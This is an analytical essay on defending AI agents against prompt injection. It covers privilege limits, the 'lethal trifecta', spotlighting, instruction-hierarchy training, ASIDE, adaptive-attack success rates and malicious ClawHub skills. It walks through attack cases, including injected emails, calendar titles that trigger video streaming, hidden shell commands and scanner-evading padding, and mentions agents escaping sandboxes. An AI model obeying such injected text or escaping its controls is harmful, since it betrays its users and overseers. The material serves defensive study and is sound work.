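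### OpenAI expects the risk to fall but not disappear

OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) is about an agent that operates a web browser for its user. The company compares prompt injection to scams and social engineering, and considers it "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'".

OpenAI is more hopeful than David C about improving the model itself. It used reinforcement learning, a method in which a model learns from its successes and failures, to train another model to attack the browser agent. The attacking model proposes an injection, gets a simulation of how the agent would respond, and revises its attempt several times. It also has access to the agent's private reasoning, which outside attackers do not. In one attack it found, a user asked for an out-of-office reply, and an email in the inbox led the agent to send the user's boss a resignation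 letter instead.

OpenAI then trained the agent to resist the attacks and released the new version to all Atlas users. The company expects repeated rounds of this to make attacks harder and more expensive, but its announcement gives no figures for how often attacks succeeded before and after the training.

### Lowering the agent's privileges

David C recommends a simple rule that came out of an online discussion between Simon Willison, the software developer who named prompt injection, and Baibhav Bista. When a model processes text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's level. One way to write this is

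permissions(agent) = permissions(user) ∩ permissions(author 1) ∩ … ∩ permissions(author *n*),

where the authors are everyone whose text the model has read. An applicant can't send email in the recruiting firm's name, so the assistant shouldn't be able to either once it has read the applicant's CV. Dongol's monitor, which withdraws tools at the first untrusted read, is one way to enforce such a limit.

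Taken literally, the rule would also prevent much of the assistant's legitimate work. Applicants aren't allowed to enter their own scores or read each other's CVs, so the assistant couldn't record scores or compare candidates. The firm would have to make exceptions, preferably for actions that a recruiter can check and undo. The rule is easier to apply to actions the task doesn't need, such as sending email.

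Willison (2026) discusses a case in which a company ignored the rule. Attackers took over prominent Instagram accounts by asking Meta's support chatbot to link the accounts to a new email address. Willison thinks this hardly counts as prompt injection, because the chatbot had the power to do what a stranger asked.

### Keeping an agent from dangerous combinations of access

Willison uses the term "lethal trifecta" for an agent's combined ability to read private data, read untrusted content, and send information out. An email assistant often has all three abilities. An attacker can email it an instruction to find a confidential document, and the assistant can then deliver the document to the attacker by sending an email or loading a web address. Willison advises removing one of the three, and he thinks the ability to send information out is usually the easiest to restrict without making the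 agent much less useful.

In June 2026 Willison praised OpenAI's new Lockdown Mode for ChatGPT for doing this. The mode limits the network requests that could carry private data to an attacker, using fixed rules that no model has to interpret. OpenAI acknowledges that injected text can still affect ChatGPT's answers. He also took the optional mode as a sign that ChatGPT's default settings don't robustly protect users against a determined attacker.

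Breaking up the trifecta prevents data theft, but other harms need other limits. An agent that cannot send anything out could still delete a firm's records.

### Monitoring agents and declining some uses

David C advises developers to log enough to recognise suspicious activity, possibly including everything the model reads and writes. An attacker will probably need several attempts to make an injection work, so failed tool calls may give early warning. Such monitoring is less useful when an attack works the first time, or when the agent's harmful actions resemble its normal ones, as in the purchasing scenario.

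David C thinks a system that can't tolerate the remaining risk may not be a good use for a language model. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners are stricter. They tell organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, and never to give them broad or unrestricted access. Yet they also note that organisations increasingly use agents in critical infrastructure and defence, where mistakes could be very serious.

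The agencies also want a person to approve high-impact actions, but people may approve dangerous ones. Willison reports on a test, published by Anthropic in August 2026, in which 1,053 paid testers used the company's coding agent. Anthropic replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6% of the testers refused it. They had been answering other requests too, and people may pay more attention if an agent asks them rarely. But a firm that relies on human approval should test whether its staff notice bad requests.

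### Whether a boundary is impossible or only missing

Models have no built-in distinction between instructions and data, but they may still be able to learn one. Next-token prediction describes a model's output, while training determines how the model arrives at it. Nothing in a model's design separates French from English, yet models learn to tell them apart very well. A model might similarly learn never to take instructions from text marked as data. Developers could also change the design, for example by giving each token a separate mark that an attacker couldn't forge by typing, though the model would still have to learn what the mark meant.

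However, a learned distinction would not give the assurance that a parameterised query does. Engineers can test it only by trying examples, and attackers will look for the ones the engineers missed. People seldom have a reason to attack a model's ability to tell French from English in this way.

Even a low failure rate can be too high if attackers can keep trying. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is

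1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If a model resists 99.9% of attempts, there is about a 63% chance that at least one of 1,000 attempts will succeed. That risk may be acceptable for an agent that summarises news but not for one that pays invoices.

Schneier's essays differ on whether prompt injection can be solved. In 2024 he expected that some researcher would "someday" separate the data from the commands. With Barath Raghavan, in *Agentic AI’s OODA Loop Problem* (2025), he wrote that prompt injection "might be unsolvable" in current models. Schneier and Raghavan (2026) called it unsolvable in *Why AI Keeps Falling for Prompt Injection Attacks*, but they also wrote that scientists don't know how much of the problem comes from the way models work and how much from the way companies train them, and that an immune model may or may not be possible.

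The admission is more convincing than the word "unsolvable". A firm deciding what to let an agent do this year can still follow the practical advice, because the advice depends on how far the firm can trust current models, not on what later ones may achieve.

### Where advocates of allowlists and signing agree or disagree

Advocates of action allowlists accept most of this view. CaMeL and the designs of Beurer-Kellner and colleagues are built on the assumption that untrusted text can mislead a model. David C refers to both as work on preventing harm through design, and he too wants deterministic safeguards on what a system can do. In *The Promptware Kill Chain*, Schneier, Brodt and colleagues (2026) also recommend assuming that an injection will get in and limiting what can happen next.

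They divide an attack into seven stages, from injection through steps such as gaining privileges and spreading to other systems, to the harm itself. In one demonstration they describe, researchers put a malicious prompt in the title of a calendar invitation. When the user asked about upcoming meetings, the assistant opened Zoom and secretly streamed video of the user. Even without stopping the prompt, a defender could have prevented the harm by not letting the assistant open Zoom on its own.

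Willison disagrees with some allowlist advocates about lists of approved commands. Snowflake's Cortex agent, for example, could run a command for displaying files without asking for approval. Researchers found that an injection could hide a second command inside it that downloaded and ran malicious code. Willison prefers to assume that an agent may try anything its process is allowed to do, and to run it in a sandbox that restricts its access to files and the network. A sandbox is still a form of allowlisting, but it controls access to resources and doesn't depend on recognising safe commands.

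The disagreement with advocates of prompt signing is larger. Schneier and Raghavan object that attackers can copy any delimiter a developer uses to mark off data. The signatures in Prompt Fencing answer this objection well, but the model must still obey the labels. Peh expects training to achieve this, while Schneier and Raghavan ask, "How do you sign semantics?" Signing the words of an instruction doesn't control how a model interprets them.

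David C also warns buyers about any product that claims to "stop" prompt injection. Alkiewicz's promise of deterministic protection is such a claim.

The Five Eyes agencies nevertheless recommend that organisations sign authorised commands, check the integrity of task definitions and restrict agents to approved versions of tools. They list the first two measures under privileges and authentication, so in their guidance a signature helps to establish who may give an agent orders. They recommend filters and an instruction hierarchy separately, to control what goes into the prompt.

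### What changed during 2026

Willison's tone changed the most clearly. In March he was unconvinced by the auto mode in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. In this mode, a second model reviews each action before it runs, and he objected that any protection relying on AI is non-deterministic. In June he discussed a public challenge in which 2,000 people tried to make an email assistant reveal a secret. None of their 6,000 attempts worked, and Willison concluded that the companies' training appears to make injection much harder. He still advised against using a model where an injection could cause irreversible damage.

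In August Anthropic made auto mode the default on most Claude Code plans. An outside company had tested it on 72 indirect-injection scenarios that Anthropic had not seen, and none of 720 attempts succeeded against three recent models. If the attempts were independent and typical of real attacks, this would suggest, with 95% confidence, a success rate below about 0.4%. But they came from only 72 scenarios, so they are weaker evidence than 720 different attacks would be. Willison wrote that he would love to believe Anthropic had solved the problem, but wanted more independent confirmation.

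Later that month the security researcher Johann Rehberger reported an attack on auto mode that worked about 80% of the time. It led the agent to unpack an archive and run a file from it that the agent hadn't identified as malicious. Willison first called this a prompt injection failure, then agreed with a reader that it wasn't one, because the model never accidentally followed an attacker's instruction. The attack shows that an agent can resist injected instructions and still run an attacker's code, so it doesn't contradict the earlier result. Both Rehberger and Willison recommend a sandbox.

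Official advice changed less. Poireault's *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns* (2026) reports that in June OWASP's Ariel Fogel still called prompt injection an "unresolved problem". In August the NCSC issued interim advice after several incidents in which AI models had acted without authorisation. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* reports that the agency told organisations not to rely solely on safeguards built into a model or agent framework. For higher-risk uses, the NCSC recommended sandboxes and blocking network connections by default, with allowlists for those an agent needs. It also warned that agents may find weaknesses in these controls and escape from a sandbox, so organisations need to be able to halt them immediately.

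## Do models obey a trust label once its signature has been checked?

In Peh's Prompt Fencing, the signature offers no further protection once the gateway has verified the signed label on an applicant's CV. The check helps only if the model then treats the sentence hidden in the CV as something the applicant wrote and doesn't obey it.

An attacker can therefore succeed in two ways. One is to get a false "trusted" label past the gateway, and the other is to get the model to follow text whose label correctly says "untrusted". Write *f* for the chance of the first and *d* for the chance of the second. If a false label always works, the chance that an attempt succeeds is

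*f* + (1 − *f*) × *d*.

Signing brings *f* close to zero but does not change *d*. Suppose *f* is 5% without signatures. If the model follows one in five injected instructions despite a correct label, signing reduces the attacker's chance of success from 24% to 20%, which hardly justifies the effort. If the model follows only one in a thousand, signing reduces it from about 5.1% to 0.1%. Signed labels therefore become more useful as models get better at obeying labels.

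This applies only to labels that a model has to act on, not to a signature that protects the firm's scoring instruction from tampering.

### Marking outside text

Researchers were marking untrusted text for models before Peh proposed signing the marks. Hines, Lopez and colleagues at Microsoft (2024) describe three ways to do this in *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting*. In each, the system prompt explains the mark and tells the model never to obey instructions in the marked text.

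The simplest method is delimiting, which puts a symbol before and after the document. Datamarking replaces every space in the document with a symbol, so the symbol also appears right beside any hidden sentence. Encoding rewrites the whole document in a code that capable models can read directly, such as base64, which represents any data with 64 characters.

Without a defence, attacks on GPT-3.5 Turbo succeeded in 50% to 60% of attempts on a summarising task. A warning in the system prompt made almost no difference, and delimiters cut the rate by about half. Datamarking reduced it to 3.1% and encoding to zero. Datamarking did not lower the model's scores on four ordinary language tests. Encoding made GPT-3.5 Turbo much worse at them, though GPT-4 could still do most of them.

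The attacks were fairly simple. Hines and colleagues generated 1,000 documents containing variations on a single attack, which told the model to reply with a particular word. They counted an attempt as successful only if the model abandoned its task completely.

They also considered an attacker who has read the system prompt. Such an attacker could type the delimiters into a document and appear to close the marked section, so Hines and colleagues advise against delimiting. For datamarking they suggest a new random mark for every request. If the mark has *k* characters from a set of *N*, an attacker guesses it with probability

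1 / *N*ᵏ,

which for five characters from a set of twenty is one in 3.2 million. Within a single application, this makes a mark about as hard to forge as anyone needs, without keys or certificates.

Hines and colleagues write that they lack a clear understanding of why marking works. Google researchers later tried a version that inserts a special token every eight characters in an email's sender, subject and body. In *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), they report that it worked mainly by breaking up the tokens of the injected instruction, which made the model less likely to react to it. If that is right, the model was having trouble recognising the instruction rather than obeying a label. A fence that leaves the CV's words intact would not have this effect, so the good results for datamarking are weak support for Prompt Fencing.

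Hines and colleagues compare spotlighting to moving the telephone network's control tones to frequencies that voices don't use. That change kept voices from triggering the controls by accident, but people could still imitate the tones deliberately.

### Training a model to respect the marks

Spotlighting relies on a model following rules it first sees in the prompt. The alternative is to teach the rules in training, as Peh hopes will happen with fences.

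Eric Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI proposed the instruction hierarchy in 2024. They trained a model on examples that combine instructions of different rank. The model learns to follow a lower-ranked instruction if it is compatible with the higher-ranked one, and to answer as if the lower-ranked instruction were absent if the two conflict. The recruiting assistant should therefore give the scores in French if a recruiter asks, and should score a CV containing a hidden command as if the command weren't there.

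StruQ, which Sizhe Chen and colleagues published the same year, has only two ranks. Reserved tokens mark one block of the prompt as instructions and another as data. Software deletes those tokens from any outside text so an attacker can't imitate them. The researchers then trained the model on prompts with a second instruction planted in the data block, paired with answers that ignore it.

SecAlign followed in 2025 and uses similar prompts, but it pairs each one with two answers, one to the user's instruction and one to the planted instruction. Training makes the first answer more likely relative to the second. The model therefore also learns which answer to avoid, whereas StruQ trains it only on the right one.

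There are good reasons to expect this kind of training to succeed. A model trained on labels has an easier task than a filter that looks for malicious wording, because it only needs to know which block a sentence is in, and the software always marks blocks the same way. Training examples are also easy to produce, because a developer can plant an instruction in any document and know in advance whether the model should follow it. A company can therefore produce millions of examples in any language or style.

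### Measuring how well a model separates instructions from data

To test this argument, researchers need a measure of how much the position of an instruction matters to a model. Zverev, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs Separate Instructions from Data?*, propose one. They treat a model as a function *g* with two inputs, an instruction *s* and some data *d*. They then add a short extra instruction *x*, called a probe, first to the data and then to the instruction, and compare the results:

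sep(*g*) = E[ *D*( *g*(*s*, *x* + *d*), *g*(*s* + *x*, *d*) ) ]

Here *g* gives the probability of every possible reply, *D* measures how much two sets of probabilities differ, and E is the average over many examples. A model that joined its two inputs would receive the same text, *s* then *x* then *d*, both times, so its score would be zero. A model that carried out the probe in one position and merely processed it in the other would get a high score.

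Nobody can calculate this directly, because there are too many possible replies and companies may not reveal the probabilities. Zverev and colleagues therefore use probes with a one-word answer that would rarely appear otherwise. In one example, the model must classify the tone of a text about a failed product launch, and the probe asks what a group of crows is called. If the reply contains "murder", the model has carried out the probe.

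To compute the practical separation score, the researchers take the examples where the model gives the word when the probe is in the instruction, and measure how often it does not give the word when the probe is in the data. Suppose a model gives the word in 80 of 100 examples when the probe is in the instruction, and in 24 of those 80 when the probe is in the data. Its score is (80 − 24)/80, or 70%. The researchers call the first figure, 80 out of 100, the model's utility.

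They tested nine models on 9,160 examples, using the system prompt for instructions and the user's message for data. The table shows their results for GPT-4 and the averages for the seven models other than GPT-3.5 and GPT-4:

| Models and treatment | Separation (%) | Utility (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Seven models, untreated | 37.5 | 67.8 |
| Seven models, best of several prompt wordings | 52.6 | 62.3 |
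| Seven models, with prompt tokens found by automated search | 44.7 | 69.9 |
| Seven models, fine-tuned to ignore probes in data | 95.5 | 50.0 |
| GPT-4, untreated | 20.8 | 83.3 |
| GPT-4, best of several prompt wordings | 95.3 | 96.6 |

Untreated models scored between 13.3% and 73.2%, so even the best one carried out more than a quarter of the probes it should have treated as data. The more capable models in a family tended to score lower, perhaps because they could manage both tasks at once. The comparison is somewhat unfair, since developers had trained these models to do what users ask.

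Fine-tuning greatly increased separation, but the fall in utility suggests that the models had partly learned to ignore probes wherever they appeared. A model that had learned to use position would still answer a probe in the instruction, but these models often ignored those probes too. Llama 2 answered 83.3% of them before fine-tuning and 16.5% after.

GPT-4's result is the encouraging one, because a better prompt was enough for it to score high on both measures. Zverev and colleagues are cautious about this result because GPT-4 had also helped write the examples. It still carried out hundreds of probes that the prompt had told it to treat as data. The researchers suspect that a real solution would require changing how models are built, but they note that experiments like theirs can't prove existing methods will never work.

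The test involves no attackers. Its probes are harmless questions, and nobody disguises them or looks for the most effective ones. A low score is a bad sign for a model that has to obey trust labels, but a high score doesn't show that the model would obey them under attack.

### Building the label into the model

A model first turns each token into an embedding, a long list of numbers that represents it. The word "approve" gets the same numbers in the developer's instruction as in the CV, so the model has to infer from the surrounding text which one the word belongs to. *ASIDE* (Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues, 2025) changes this step so that the word gets different numbers in each.

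The software tells the model which tokens are data. For those tokens, the model takes the numbers in the embedding two at a time and rotates each pair by 90 degrees:

(*a*, *b*) → (−*b*, *a*)

A pair (3, 1) in an instruction becomes (−1, 3) in data. Rotation doesn't change the length of the embeddings or the angles between them, so the words of the CV keep their relations to one another. It also adds no new values for the model to learn. The researchers then fine-tune the model on about 52,000 ordinary examples of instructions with accompanying text, none of which are attacks.

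The software rotates the embedding of every token in a CV, including any marker the applicant types. Because the label is now this rotation rather than text, nobody can forge it by writing something in the CV.

On six open models with 7 to 13 billion parameters, ASIDE raised the separation score by 12.3 to 44.1 percentage points over the same models with delimiters and a prompt explaining them. Utility stayed about the same in most cases. The models also resisted indirect injection better, as these averages show:

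| Benchmark | Attack success with delimiters (%) | Attack success with ASIDE (%) |
|---|---|---|
| BIPIA, text | 14.7 | 4.9 |
| BIPIA, code | 15.3 | 8.8 |
| StruQ, attacks similar to its training data | 45.6 | 28.1 |
| StruQ, other attacks | 45 | 36 |

The averages combine very different results. On the first StruQ test, the success rate for Qwen 3 fell from 47.0% to 8.1%, while the rate for Llama 2 7B hardly changed. The success rate rose in a few cases.

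The most useful experiment for trust labels is a smaller one by Zverev and colleagues. They took an ASIDE model and 1,000 examples with a probe in the data, and changed only the probe's embeddings, to those of an instruction. The model then carried out the probe almost twice as often, so the label itself caused part of the model's resistance. Peh's test of Prompt Fencing did not isolate the label in this way.

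Even so, attacks on ASIDE models succeeded far too often for an agent that sends email. The researchers deliberately left out safety training, and combining it with ASIDE might do much better. They also tested only single exchanges in which every token is clearly an instruction or data. But an agent might read a CV, write itself a note about it and later act on the note. The software would then have to classify the note's tokens as instructions or data. The same difficulty arises when an agent signs its own derived prompts.

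### What adaptive attackers did to these defences

Most of the results so far come from attacks that existed before the defence or took no account of it. Narisetty and colleagues collect later attack success rates for the trained defences, from 0 (no attack succeeds) to 1 (every attack succeeds). Against GPT-4o mini, which OpenAI had trained on the instruction hierarchy, existing attacks had a success rate of 0.68 on one benchmark and 0.75 on another. Against StruQ, adaptive attacks had a success rate of 0.80 to 1.00 on the first benchmark and about 1.00 on the second. Against SecAlign, the rates were 0.46 and 0.88.

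*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested twelve defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Most had originally reported attack success rates near zero, but adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. Spotlighting, one of the twelve, let through as little as 1% of a fixed set of attacks but more than 95% of adaptive ones.

None of the twelve defenses used signed labels. The spotlighting result also calls for some care in interpretation, because Nasr and colleagues describe a version with delimiters, which Hines and colleagues had advised against. A signature would stop an attacker from forging such a delimiter.

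But the attacks probably did not depend on forgery. Nasr and colleagues found no measurable difference between the types of attack that succeeded with the prompt-based defences and without them. If attackers had relied on imitating the marks, the types should have differed, because an undefended model has no marks to imitate. StruQ provides similar evidence. Its software already deletes imitation markers, so its labels have the property that a signature is meant to provide, but adaptive attacks still made the model ignore them.

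The study is therefore a good reason to distrust any claim about signed labels based on tests with fixed attacks, including Peh's result of no successes in 300 attempts. It doesn't show that a model could never learn to obey labels. Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers large amounts of computing power to find out whether the defences could fail, not how much effort that would take. Many real attackers have less time, and the biggest and most recent models have had much more training against injection than StruQ's models had.

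### Why one attempt is not enough

By November 2025, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5, training had progressed enough that the model resisted most single injection attempts, but attackers who could try repeatedly were much more likely to succeed. Narisetty and colleagues cite Anthropic's figures, in which adaptive indirect injections succeeded 4.7% of the time when attackers had one attempt. With ten attempts, attackers succeeded at least once 33.6% of the time, and with a hundred, 63.0%.

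An attacker who emails a firm's agent can usually try again, and a failed attempt may go unnoticed because the agent carries on with its work. The success rate for a single attempt therefore describes the risk to a firm only if something limits how often attackers can try.

The success rate rises more slowly over repeated attempts than it would if every attempt had the same independent chance of success. In that case, a 4.7% rate would give a 38% chance of at least one success in ten attempts and a more than 99% chance in a hundred. The rise is probably slower because attacks succeed quickly in some situations and almost always fail in others. A firm is at less risk if its own application is one where they almost always fail, but it can find this out only by testing that application.

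VentureBeat reports an extreme example of such differences from the February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, the document in which the company describes its tests of the model. In a restricted coding environment, none of 200 injection attempts succeeded, even without extra safeguards. When the model operated a graphical interface with windows and buttons, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. By the 200th attempt, the success rate was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. Since both settings used the same model, a claim that a model "resists injection" means little without the setting and the number of attempts.

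### How well frontier models resisted in 2026

In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 had the lowest attack success rate yet seen on a prompt injection benchmark run by Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models. But on safety tests for coding and computer use, it scored between two earlier Claude models.

Digital Applied (2026), an agency that analysed the system card, reports a 0.41% success rate for adaptive attacks on coding tasks, compared with 2.09% for the earlier Claude Opus 4.8. The test allowed 200 attempts per scenario. If 0.41% is the share of scenarios in which at least one of the 200 attempts worked, it is an excellent result. If it is the share of individual attempts that worked, it is less reassuring, because 200 independent attempts at that rate would succeed at least once about 56% of the time. Either way, the new model's rate was about a fifth of the older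 one's.

OpenAI published figures for GPT-6 Sol on October 7, 2026. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports that the model resisted 99.99% of direct injections and 97.13% of indirect ones, so it failed against about 1 in 10,000 direct attacks and about 1 in 35 indirect ones. The second figure matters more here because a trust label is mainly meant to keep a model from obeying instructions in a document or tool result. A failure rate of 1 in 35 is low enough for many uses, but not for an agent that pays invoices from strangers' emails without any other check.

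The evidence on Google's Gemini 4 family comes from PromptArmor, a security vendor. Its *FrontierBreach* benchmark tests models on long office tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio, with attacks modelled on ones the company has seen in real use. PromptArmor says *FrontierBreach* is the only known benchmark on which any attack has succeeded against Gemini 4 Carbon. The model apparently withstood the other tests in use, which no one could have expected of a 2024 model, but it failed at least once when the attacks and tasks became more realistic. PromptArmor sells protection against such attacks and so has an interest in finding them, but others can check whether an attack succeeded.

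Jailbreaking tests, in which the user makes the forbidden request, measure how well a model keeps its maker's rules under pressure. They provide little evidence about injection, such as whether the model would obey a stranger's sentence in a CV. For example, Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* covers jailbreaking. It gives the chance that a single attempt gets past a model's safeguards against helping with chemical weapons as 1.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Gemini 4 Neon, both from November 2026.

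Anthropic and OpenAI have both released newer models since Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Sol. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 came out on November 9 (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026), and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 models followed later that month. Given the trend, the new models probably resist injection at least as well as the ones they replace. But the results for Opus 4.6 are a reason not to assume that a good score carries over to a new setting, let alone to a new model.

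Developers train all these models to give tool results less authority than the user's request, and the software marks which text is a tool result. In that sense, the tests already measure how well models obey trust labels without signatures. Current models obey them in the great majority of single attempts, a real improvement since Zverev and colleagues first measured separation. This makes an accurate label worth having, but not reliable enough to be a firm's only defense where attackers can keep trying and one success would be serious.

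The figures may also overstate how much the labels contribute. A model can reject an injected instruction because it looks suspicious, regardless of where it came from. That would not help against an instruction that looks like ordinary business, such as a request in a covering letter to send the applicant the names of the other candidates.

### An experiment that would settle it

The value of signed labels depends on how a model trained on them behaves under adaptive attack, and on whether the same labels would work as well unsigned. One experiment could measure both.

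Researchers would train a model to follow instructions only in segments labeled "trusted", then test it in two versions of the same application. In one, a gateway would verify a signature on every label. The control would use the same labels, training and prompt rules but no signatures, and the application would instead remove any imitation labels from outside text. Attackers would know the full design of both versions and could revise their attempts after each failure. The researchers would report how often attacks succeeded within one, ten and a hundred attempts, and the share of legitimate tasks the model still completed.

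Putting the same sentence in a trusted segment and then in an untrusted one, much as Zverev and colleagues do with their probes, would test whether the label itself has an effect. A model that ignored the sentence in both places would be reacting to its wording, or would have become less likely to follow instructions in general.

The test would need about 2,300 independent attempts in each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between success rates of 1% and 2%. Even if 3,000 such attempts all failed, researchers could conclude with 95% confidence only that the success rate was below about 0.1%.

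The test should also include attackers with different kinds of access. Some, like the job applicant, could only write outside text. The two versions would probably perform about equally against them, because the control already removes imitation labels. Others could change prompts in storage or on the way to the gateway, and could relabel a CV as trusted in the control but not in the signed version. If the signed version stopped these attackers and the model also resisted the first group, signing labels would be worthwhile wherever prompts pass through several systems. If the first group often succeeded in both versions, the priority would be better training or limits on what the agent can do, because the model would be disobeying labels that were already correct.

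## Does knowing who wrote a text show that it is safe to follow?

Even if a model always obeyed trust labels, someone would still have to decide which texts to label trusted. With signing, an obvious rule is to trust text from known authors. Suppose the recruiting firm installs a skill for arranging interviews, signed by a consultancy it has worked with for years. The firm may conclude that the consultancy wrote the skill, that the consultancy is honest, and that the firm's agent can follow the skill without causing harm.

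The signature is direct evidence only that the consultancy wrote or approved the skill. The firm needs other evidence that the consultancy is honest and that the skill is harmless in the firm's circumstances. Either assumption can be wrong, as examples from ordinary software show.

### Signed malware and stolen keys

Stuxnet, the malware that damaged centrifuges at an Iranian uranium enrichment plant, was discovered in 2010. It installed drivers with valid signatures from Realtek and JMicron, two Taiwanese hardware companies that had not written them. The attackers had apparently stolen the companies' private keys and used them to sign the drivers.

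Attackers broke into the system that SolarWinds, an American software company, used to build its network-management software, and inserted a back door into an update before the signing step. SolarWinds then signed the update itself, so the attackers didn't need to steal a key. Up to 18,000 customers installed the update before the attack was discovered in December 2020. The signature correctly identified SolarWinds, and the company meant no harm, but the update was dangerous.

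In *Certified Malware* (2017), Kim, Kwon and Dumitraș looked beyond the famous cases by combining antivirus reports with records of files on users' computers. They checked what else each malware sample's certificate had signed. If a certificate had also signed an honest company's programs, its key had probably been stolen. If it had signed only malware, someone had probably obtained it by fraud, for example by posing as a real company that made no software.

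One study examined 325 signed malware samples and found that 189 had valid signatures, made with 111 different certificates. The other 136 had malformed signatures that any proper check would reject. Even these could be useful to an attacker, because at least 34 antivirus products sometimes missed malware with a signature copied from a legitimate program. Those products treated a file as more trustworthy because it had a signature, without checking the signature properly.

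Software registries, the public sites from which developers download ready-made components, have since added more evidence about where a package came from. A registry's own signature shows only that a download matches what somebody uploaded, and a release uploaded with a stolen access token gets the same signature as a genuine one (Nesbitt, 2026, *Signing and Attestations Across Package Registries*). Some registries therefore also publish provenance attestations, which are signed statements about a package's origin, such as the source code and build process that produced it.

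In December 2024, attackers published malicious releases of Ultralytics, a Python software project. The first releases came out of the project's real release process and had valid attestations. The attackers uploaded a later batch with a leaked token, and those releases had no attestations. According to Nesbitt, this difference let investigators tell the two groups apart. But a user who accepted every release with a valid attestation would have installed the first batch.

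### How little ClawHub's scanners agreed

Skills raise the same problem, with the difference that much of the danger may be in ordinary prose. OpenClaw is an AI agent, and ClawHub is the public marketplace where its users get skills. In May 2026, Koc, Erichsen and colleagues, in *ClawHub Security Signals*, published data on the latest versions of 67,453 skills. The researchers worked for the OpenClaw Foundation and NVIDIA, and they compared three scanners that ClawHub ran on every skill:

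| Scanner | What it examines | Skills flagged | Flagged among 206 that ClawHub judged malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| VirusTotal | Bundled files, using about 70 antivirus engines | 5,225 (7.7%) | 150 |
| Static analysis | Patterns in code and text | 4,434 (6.6%) | 26 |
| SkillSpector | Instructions and declared capabilities | 32,856 (48.7%) | 14 |

For two scanners that flag the sets of skills *A* and *B*, the researchers measured agreement as

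|*A* ∩ *B*| / |*A* ∪ *B*|,

the number flagged by both divided by the number flagged by either. No pair scored above 10.4%, and after a correction for chance the agreement was close to zero. All three scanners flagged the same skill in only 468 cases, or 0.69% of the total. Of the skills with any flag, 81.9% had one from a single scanner.

Koc and colleagues attribute this to the scanners examining different things. That explanation is convincing for the results as a whole, but SkillSpector's figure of 14 is weaker evidence than it looks. SkillSpector had no result for 192 of the 206 malicious skills, and it flagged all 14 of the others.

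Of the 206 skills, 50 had not been flagged by any scanner. ClawHub judged them malicious based on other information, including where they came from and moderation history. This supports the view that knowing a skill's origin can help where inspecting its content fails. But a language model produced nearly all of these verdicts, and the researchers do not treat them as confirmed.

A skill from a trustworthy author can still have a security weakness. A known OpenClaw maintainer published a skill for controlling a Roku television device. The skill was genuine and did its job, but it also accepted commands through inadequately disclosed channels, with no clear control over who could use them. ClawHub rated it suspicious. A signature would have correctly identified the author but would not have fixed the weakness.

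### ClawHub has not announced signing for skills

In May, signing was the last step in ClawHub's planned process for checking skills, and the researchers marked it as proposed. Signing does not appear to have been introduced since. OpenClaw's *Publishing*, in a version from late November 2026, describes how the marketplace checks that a publisher's token is valid for the chosen account, then holds each release until automated security checks finish. It mentions no signing step for skills. OpenClaw's *Security Audits* advises users to consider a skill's owner, source, version and popularity, but does not list a signature.

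ClawHub does provide other evidence of origin. Since June, every skill has come with a card that names its publisher, and OpenClaw says the marketplace verifies this information itself. A command for checking an installed skill can also return a link to the exact version of its source code, but OpenClaw limits this to sources that ClawHub has resolved on its own servers, as opposed to links that a publisher only declared. According to OpenClaw's *How ClawHub Works*, each published version is a permanent record that nobody can alter.

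Together, these measures give users who trust ClawHub much of what a signature would. A separate signature from the author would matter most if someone broke into the marketplace or if a skill reached the user by another route.

Controlling an account name also does not prove that a publisher is the organisation the name suggests. *Scope Squatting on ClawHub Exposes AI Supply Chain Risks* (Underhill, June 2026) drew attention to people claiming name prefixes that users associate with someone else. ClawHub's rules now require a plugin package's prefix to match the account that publishes it, and bar publishers from tagging their own skills "trusted" or "verified". But the rules also include a procedure for organisations whose names somebody else has already claimed.

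### What verified identity would have changed

The first wave of attacks on ClawHub came soon after its launch. Koi Security audited 2,857 skills and found 341 malicious ones, a number it later raised to 824 as the marketplace grew. Unit 42, the threat research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes one account from this period in *OpenClaw’s Skill Marketplace and the Emerging AI Supply Chain Threat*. The account had put the same harmful payload into most of the skills it published.

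ClawHub could already block everything from such an account, since it knew which account had published each skill. Verifying legal identities would have made it harder for a blocked publisher to come back under a new name.

After the first wave, ClawHub began screening skills with VirusTotal and its own system, ClawScan. Unit 42 studied the marketplace from February to May 2026 and still found five malicious skills that ClawHub had not blocked. After Unit 42 reported the skills, OpenClaw deleted them and banned the accounts.

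Two of the five posed as assistants for financial traders. One account published both on May 17, using the same delivery method as the first wave but with a new server and a new data-stealing program. The skills sent the agent to an outside web page for a supposed setup step. If the publisher had signed the skills, the signatures would have been valid but would have covered only the skills' own files. The harmful commands were on the web page, where the publisher could change them at any time.

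A third skill hid a similar attack in a file with 22 megabytes of padding, which made it too large for many scanners to process. A signature would have covered the padding along with everything else.

The fourth skill offered advice on financial products. Every time a user asked a question, it fetched a list of about 60 products from the publisher's website and instructed the agent to recommend them through links that earned the publisher a commission. The publisher could change the advice after installation by editing the list. A signature would have proved that the skill was unchanged, but it would not have warned users that the recommendations could change from day to day.

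The last skill had agents pool their users' cryptocurrency in a wallet that the operator controlled. The operator could buy a new token at the lowest price before allocating any to the agents, then sell after outside buyers had pushed the price up. A verified identity might have deterred this scheme, because victims and the police would have known whom to pursue.

Knowing who published the skills would therefore have helped mainly to deter attackers and to respond after discovery. To detect such skills, Unit 42 recommends that organisations confirm who published a skill, but also read its files line by line and watch for network connections that its documentation does not mention.

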